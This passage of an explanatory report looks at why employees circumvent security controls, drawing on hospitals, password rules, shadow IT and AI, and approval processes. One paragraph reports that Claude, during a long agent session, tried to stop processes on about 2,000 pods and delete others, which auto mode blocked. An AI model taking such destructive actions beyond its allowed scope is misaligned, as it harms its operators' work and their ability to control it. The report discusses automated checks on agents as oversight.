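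Security practitioners familiar with AI companies also expect resistance. Removing access that people don't need is relatively easy, but it is harder to find ways for them to do their jobs with less access than they have now. People dislike changing how they work, particularly if the change adds steps. Explaining the threat helps only to a limited extent, because the danger may still not feel real to them. Some staff threaten to join a competitor if the company adds what they regard as "security theatre", measures that look protective but achieve little.

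These are practitioners' impressions, and nobody has counted the threats or checked how many people carry them out. Complaining or resigning over a rule is also not the same as circumventing it. But if managers grant exceptions to the people they most fear losing, the company may end up with weak security even though nobody broke a rule.

AI could reduce some of the burden. SELinux, a Linux security system, can specify in great detail what each program may do, but writing the rules for a new program is slow and tedious. An AI model could write and test them. Auto mode already does something similar by checking actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. But attackers would then try to fool the AI, and a model that can grant access could do serious damage if they succeeded.

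### How far the comparison with other workplaces holds

AI company staff face deadlines too. In 2024, OpenAI expected to have little time to test its model GPT-4o before launch. According to the Sun Journal, a company representative said executives had agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the evaluations found anything alarming. OpenAI's team held rehearsals and booked people in several cities to run the tests. By the company's account, it planned around the deadline rather than skipping the tests. In contrast, the energy company team that shared a password to win a £6 million contract had not planned for a colleague's absence.

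Competition can make delays do more harm to a company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra. A manager who expects a rival to release a model next week has reason to resent a review that takes two weeks. But other industries have competitors too, and commercial pressure alone does not show that anyone evaded a review.

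People seem to react to frequent false alarms in much the same way everywhere. Doctors at the Dutch hospital saw so many warnings that they dismissed them unread, and developers approve nearly every permission prompt. There is no obvious reason to expect AI researchers to be more patient with a monitoring system that kept blocking harmless experiments.

It is less clear whether it matters who gets hurt. Most victims of a misused powerful model will be outsiders, so an employee who thinks only of personal consequences has little reason to be careful. But that is also true of a nurse whose shortcuts may harm patients, or a teacher who puts students' data into an unapproved app. AI companies may be unusual in how many of their employees worry about the harm. Campbell, for example, joined OpenAI because of its mission to benefit humanity. In the surveys, personal ethics was one of the better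 predictors of compliance.

People could also use their strong convictions to justify a workaround. A researcher who believes that AI could soon become dangerous, and that their own work would make it safer, may see a slow approval process as adding to the danger. Siponen and Vance would call this an appeal to higher loyalties, the justification that correlated most strongly in their study with people's intention to break a rule. Nobody appears to have tested whether staff who care about safety are more likely to follow the rules or just find it easier to justify breaking them.

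Very rare disasters create a problem that people can't solve by learning from experience. As an invented example, suppose that each time someone bypasses a restriction, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. A company has 2,000 employees, and each bypasses the restriction 200 times a year. The chance that a particular employee causes a catastrophe that year is about 1 in 5,000, so nearly everyone will conclude from experience that the workaround is safe. But together they bypass the restriction 400,000 times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

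1 − (1 − 0.000001)^400,000 ≈ 33%.

A nurse who skips a barcode scan may hear about a colleague who gave the wrong medicine. AI company staff would have no such warning if the first serious failure were the catastrophe itself. There may be smaller warnings first, and the incidents of 2026 arguably provided several. The real probability is also unknown, so a company can't use this calculation to decide how strict to be.

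Agents that act with an employee's permissions are probably the biggest departure from the ordinary workplace. When an office worker borrows a login, the damage is usually limited to what one person can do in a working day, but an agent can keep going all night. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (units in which software runs) and to delete others, which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. According to Anthropic, auto mode stopped it. If a developer had bypassed all checks that morning to save a few clicks, everything the agent did afterwards would have gone unchecked.

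The audit trail also becomes less reliable. If an agent uses an engineer's credentials and the system records only whose credentials they were, the log will show the engineer's name, just as it shows the name of whoever logged in first when staff share a smartcard. But the engineer may have been asleep at the time and have no idea what the agent did.

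## What organisations can do about workarounds

When many developers approved Claude Code's permission prompts out of habit or switched them off, Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with an automated check. An employer whose staff share passwords or use unapproved tools can likewise change the security control or try to change how staff behave.

In the earlier inequality, people circumvent a control when the cost of complying (C) is greater than the workaround's own cost (W) plus the expected penalty (pF) and their share of the expected harm (sH). Each possible response changes one of these terms:

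| Response | Effect on the choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the control | C disappears | So does any protection it gave |
| Make it cheaper | C falls for everyone | It may cost money or weaken the control |
| Supply an approved alternative | C falls because people can do the task within the rules | People may still prefer the tool they know |
| Speed up exceptions | C falls for people whose work the rule doesn't fit | Exceptions may pile up |
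| Make bypass technically impossible | W rises | People may find another route or leave the work undone |
| Detect and punish | p and F rise | People may hide what they do |

The best response depends on why people are circumventing the control, so an employer should find that out first.

### Learning from a workaround

*"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* describes home-made security as a working compromise between protecting the organisation and getting the job done, and argues that organisations can turn it into official measures that also help people work. As an example, take the nurses who had to record the minute a patient entered the operating theatre. The computer was two minutes' walk away and rejected future times, so they stayed logged in and turned off the monitor. A hospital could learn from this in five steps:

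1. **Find the workaround without blame.** If a manager asks who has been leaving sessions open, the answer will probably be nobody. Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, suggests asking employees which AI tools they use and what the tools save them. A similar question would work on a ward. The hospital should also watch people work, because some nurses may have learned the workaround as normal practice.
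2. **Identify the need behind it.** The nurses need to enter an accurate time without logging in twice. A poster telling them to log out would do nothing about this.
3. **Measure the time lost.** If a second login takes 90 seconds and the department handles 40 patients a day, following the rule costs an hour a day. The hospital should record interruptions as well as minutes.
4. **Redesign the control with the staff concerned.** The system could accept times a few minutes ahead, as the paper records did, or the hospital could put a computer by the theatre door. The nurses would know if patients often get held up on the way, which would make a predicted time wrong.
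5. **Check for new workarounds.** A few weeks later, somebody should walk round and look at the screens again. Nurses might now be entering a guess and never correcting it, which would mean fewer open sessions but less accurate records.

Support for this approach comes mostly from interviews. Nobody seems to have tested whether organisations that use it end up with fewer workarounds than those that don't.

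### Dropping password rules

If a control provides little protection, the simplest solution is to remove it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid organisations that follow them from imposing two common password rules: periodic changes and a required mixture of character types. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that a password has been compromised. In an earlier edition, NIST had said only that organisations "should not" impose the two rules.

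NIST relies on other protections instead. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only check, or eight if there is a second one, such as a code from a phone. The service must reject passwords on a list of common or stolen ones, limit the number of wrong guesses, and allow password managers. Most of this requires no effort from the user, although a 15-character password can be a burden.

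There is good evidence against requiring passwords to mix different types of characters. According to NIST, analyses of stolen password databases found that such rules helped less than expected, because users respond to them predictably. Someone who wanted "password" will probably choose "Password1", or "Password1!" if a symbol is also required, and attackers can guess these too.

NCSC's *Problems forcing regular password expiry* gives two reasons for dropping forced expiry: an attacker who has the old password can often work out the new one, and people who have to change a password often choose a weaker one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter's research on real password histories supports the first reason. The second is less certain, because many people just change a digit, which leaves the password about as strong as it was. NIST's appendix on password strength gives no evidence about expiry.

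EDUCAUSE's *Time for Password Expiration to Die* (2017) cites two instructors at SANS, a security training company, who said that password expiry had never slowed them or their team down, presumably when breaking into systems. Their experience is useful, but it doesn't show how often expiry stops less skilled attackers.

The new rules don't guarantee good passwords. ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book* pointed out that the earlier edition's eight-character minimum still let people choose passwords much like their old ones. The 15-character minimum partly fixes this, but a long password can still be predictable. The list of banned passwords catches only exact matches, so a small variation may get through.

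Ending password expiry also removes a safeguard against old shared passwords. At the energy company, some people still had a shared password after leaving or changing jobs, and a compulsory change would eventually have locked them out. An employer that stops routine changes should therefore change a shared password whenever somebody who knows it leaves.

### Quicker logins in hospitals

Hospitals need logins, but they can make them quicker. With badge-tap single sign-on, a clinician typically enters a password or PIN and taps a badge at the start of a shift. For the next four to 13 hours, a tap is enough, and the software fills in the passwords for other systems. The computer locks when the clinician walks away and reopens their work where they left off when they return, so they have less reason to put a cup over the sensor to keep it from locking.

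Gellert, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Time Savings and Financial Value of Workstation Single Sign-On*, studied one of these products in 55 British and Irish hospitals. They timed logins with a stopwatch and found that single sign-on made logging in to a computer 60.5% faster on average. The improvement ranged from about 12% to 92% across hospitals.

The estimate of total time saved is much less reliable. The paper gives an average of 316 hours per clinician per year, but its totals of 3.34 million hours and 43,856 clinicians work out at about 76. Even the lower figure is partly hypothetical, because clinicians estimated how often they would have logged in before the change if they had used no workarounds. At East Cheshire, this method gives a saving of more than 450 hours a year, or about two hours every working day. Staff who had been sharing logins or leaving sessions open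 never spent that time logging in, so a faster login could not have saved it.

The researchers also had no true "before" measurement for 35 of the 55 hospitals, all in and around Glasgow. These 35 already had the product, so the researchers timed logins on computers that didn't have it yet.

Judging by American figures, the real savings may be much smaller. *How single sign-on within EHRs can save clinicians time*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 12,903 users at 19 hospitals logged in 184,606 times in a week. Gellert and colleagues put the saving at 20.4 seconds per login. At that rate, the average user would have saved four or five minutes a week, and busy clinicians more.

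None of this shows whether clinicians stopped sharing logins. Gellert and colleagues say sharing was common before the change but give no figures from before or after it. Gellert and three co-authors work for or advise Imprivata, which sells the product.

Faster logins would probably reduce sharing among people who do it to save time. But many of the Israeli students and interns borrowed logins because they had no account or lacked the necessary permissions, and a faster login would solve neither problem. Staff can also share badges, just as staff in the English pharmacies shared smartcards.

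Other research suggests that clinicians don't object to security itself. In *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange*, emergency clinicians said that single sign-on encouraged them to use the official system for sharing records, while frequent logouts discouraged them. In *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress*, participants considered swiping a card and entering a PIN quick and simple, and would accept login steps that seemed proportionate to the information they got.

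Employers can also make timeouts less annoying. At NIST's middle level of security, logging in requires two checks, such as a password and a phone code. But after an idle timeout, a user can return with just a password or fingerprint if the session's overall time limit has not run out. That limit should be no more than 24 hours.

### Official advice on shadow IT and shadow AI

A faster login doesn't help someone who has no approved tool for the job. In its 2023 guidance on shadow IT, the NCSC advises organisations to anticipate what staff will need and avoid unnecessary restrictions, such as blocking all file sharing with outsiders. Organisations should also have a simple, prompt process for requests. Someone who needs an unusual service should quickly get controlled access, and the organisation can tighten the controls later.

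When a security team finds an unapproved service, the NCSC recommends meeting the need behind it, for example by moving the data to an official platform. In *Spotlight on shadow IT*, Simon B gives the example of staff who use an unapproved messaging app because they have no official one, and says their employer should provide one and not reprimand them. The NCSC also lists technical measures, such as network scanners and software that manages employees' devices, but warns that managing devices this way can take a lot of work in a large organisation.

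The NCSC's September 2026 post takes much the same approach to shadow AI, advising organisations to reduce the risk rather than assume they can eliminate it. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He recommended openly discussing the tools staff want and setting clear limits on their use. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the NCSC as saying that it does not recommend that people stop using AI.

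The 2023 guidance cites no studies, and press reports mention only one piece of research that the 2026 post cites, Microsoft's survey with its unusually high figure of 71%. However, other research supports some of the advice:

- **Meeting the underlying need.** Interviews at the energy company and the Australian infrastructure operators suggest that slow or inadequate official systems lead people to find their own. But an approved alternative may not win back people who use their own tool out of habit.
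- **Answering requests quickly.** The energy company's experience with SharePoint supports this, though only as a rough comparison with shared folders.
- **Not blaming staff.** Doctors at the Dutch hospital hid their login sharing from researchers, so it is reasonable to expect people to hide things from an employer who might punish them. But nobody seems to have compared how much employees report under blame-free and punitive policies.

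### A slow approval process and a fast one

A security team could compare approval processes by estimating how much time each takes and how many unsafe tools each leaves in use. In a hypothetical company, for example, employees want to use 200 new tools a year, 20 of which are unsafe.

The company's current process for approving a tool takes three months. Each review uses 15 hours of staff time, and the employee who requested the tool loses another 12 hours working without it. Employees submit only 80 of the 200 tools for approval and use the other 120 without it. The review catches 90% of unsafe tools.

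The proposed process takes two days and three hours of staff time. Employees now submit 180 tools, but the quicker check catches only half of the unsafe ones. A third option uses the quick check for most tools and the full review for the 30 that would handle the most sensitive data, which include 12 of the 18 unsafe tools submitted. Suppose that unsafe tools are otherwise spread evenly and that employees obey every refusal:

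| | Slow | Fast | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools submitted | 80 | 180 | 180 |
| Staff hours | 2,160 | 540 | 1,260 |
| Tools used without approval | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe tools used without approval | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsafe tools approved by mistake | 0.8 | 9 | 4.2 |
| **Unsafe tools in use** | **12.8** | **11** | **6.2** |

The fast process takes a quarter of the staff time that the slow one does and is slightly safer overall, even though its check is much worse at catching unsafe tools. If that check caught fewer than 40% of them, the slow process would be safer.

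The mixed process looks best, but only if employees wait for the full review. If 60% of those who want the 30 sensitive tools use them without approval, as employees do under the slow process, about 12.7 unsafe tools remain in use, almost as many as under the slow process. The company might prevent this by offering a limited version of the tool during the review, for example with no customer data. The NCSC recommends this sort of controlled early access.

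The team could find the staff hours in its own records. It would have to estimate unapproved use from anonymous surveys and network logs. It could test the quick check by running a full review on some of the same cases.

### The case for strict controls

A control that is technically impossible to bypass doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. If a system rejects a common password, an employee can't use it. But few controls are this hard to get round. Device-management software can keep login keys on approved devices, for example, but NIST accepts that a determined user can share any means of logging in. Blocking one route may also lead people to a worse one, such as photographing a screen to get text into a banned AI tool.

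Detecting workarounds can be useful even if an employer doesn't punish most of the people it catches. Logs can show which unapproved tools are popular, and so what staff need. Research on punishment suggests that a real chance of being caught deters people more than a harsh penalty does, though the evidence is mixed. The NCSC's no-blame advice concerns people who turned to shadow IT to do their jobs, so an employer can follow it and still punish somebody who looks up a celebrity's medical file.

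Some controls are worth their burden. Barcode scanners in hospitals, for example, apparently prevented many mistakes even though nurses often overrode them. People circumvent a control because complying is burdensome, but that doesn't show that the control is a bad one. To decide that, an employer has to count all the harm the control prevents, including harm to patients and customers. Although NIST dropped two password rules, it requires US federal agencies to have their staff use login methods that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away their passwords.

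Staff can also underestimate threats. In the Microsoft survey, only 32% of respondents were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data put into consumer AI tools, and 29% about the security of their organisation's IT systems. Some of the others may have had nothing sensitive to share, but employees at the energy company wrongly thought that deleting files from a memory stick made them safe. This is a good reason not to leave every decision to staff, but a weaker one for relying on rules that need their cooperation, because security training changes what people know more reliably than what they do. Where people can't see a danger, automatic protection, such as encrypting every memory stick before handing it out, is likely to work better than a strict rule about deleting files.

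Exceptions may also become permanent gaps. OpenAI's monitoring exemption for weaker models left such a gap. An employer can give every exception an end date and a named person who must renew it, but if renewal is slow, people may keep using the exception after it expires, which would make it a workaround. None of the research described here measured how often exceptions outlast the reason for them.

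Easy approval can also make an unsafe tool seem respectable. The invented example left this out by treating every unsafe tool as equally dangerous. If a tool instead gets three times as many users once the company approves it, and the risk rises in proportion, the slow process has a risk score of 12 + 3 × 0.8 = 14.4 and the fast one has 2 + 3 × 9 = 29, making the fast process about twice as risky. The two processes are equally risky if approval increases the number of users by about 22%.

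On the other hand, approval lets the company negotiate a contract, set up accounts it can monitor and tell users what data to keep out, all of which should reduce the harm per user. There doesn't seem to be any research on which effect is larger. A company could get some idea by counting a tool's users before and after approving it and checking what data they enter.
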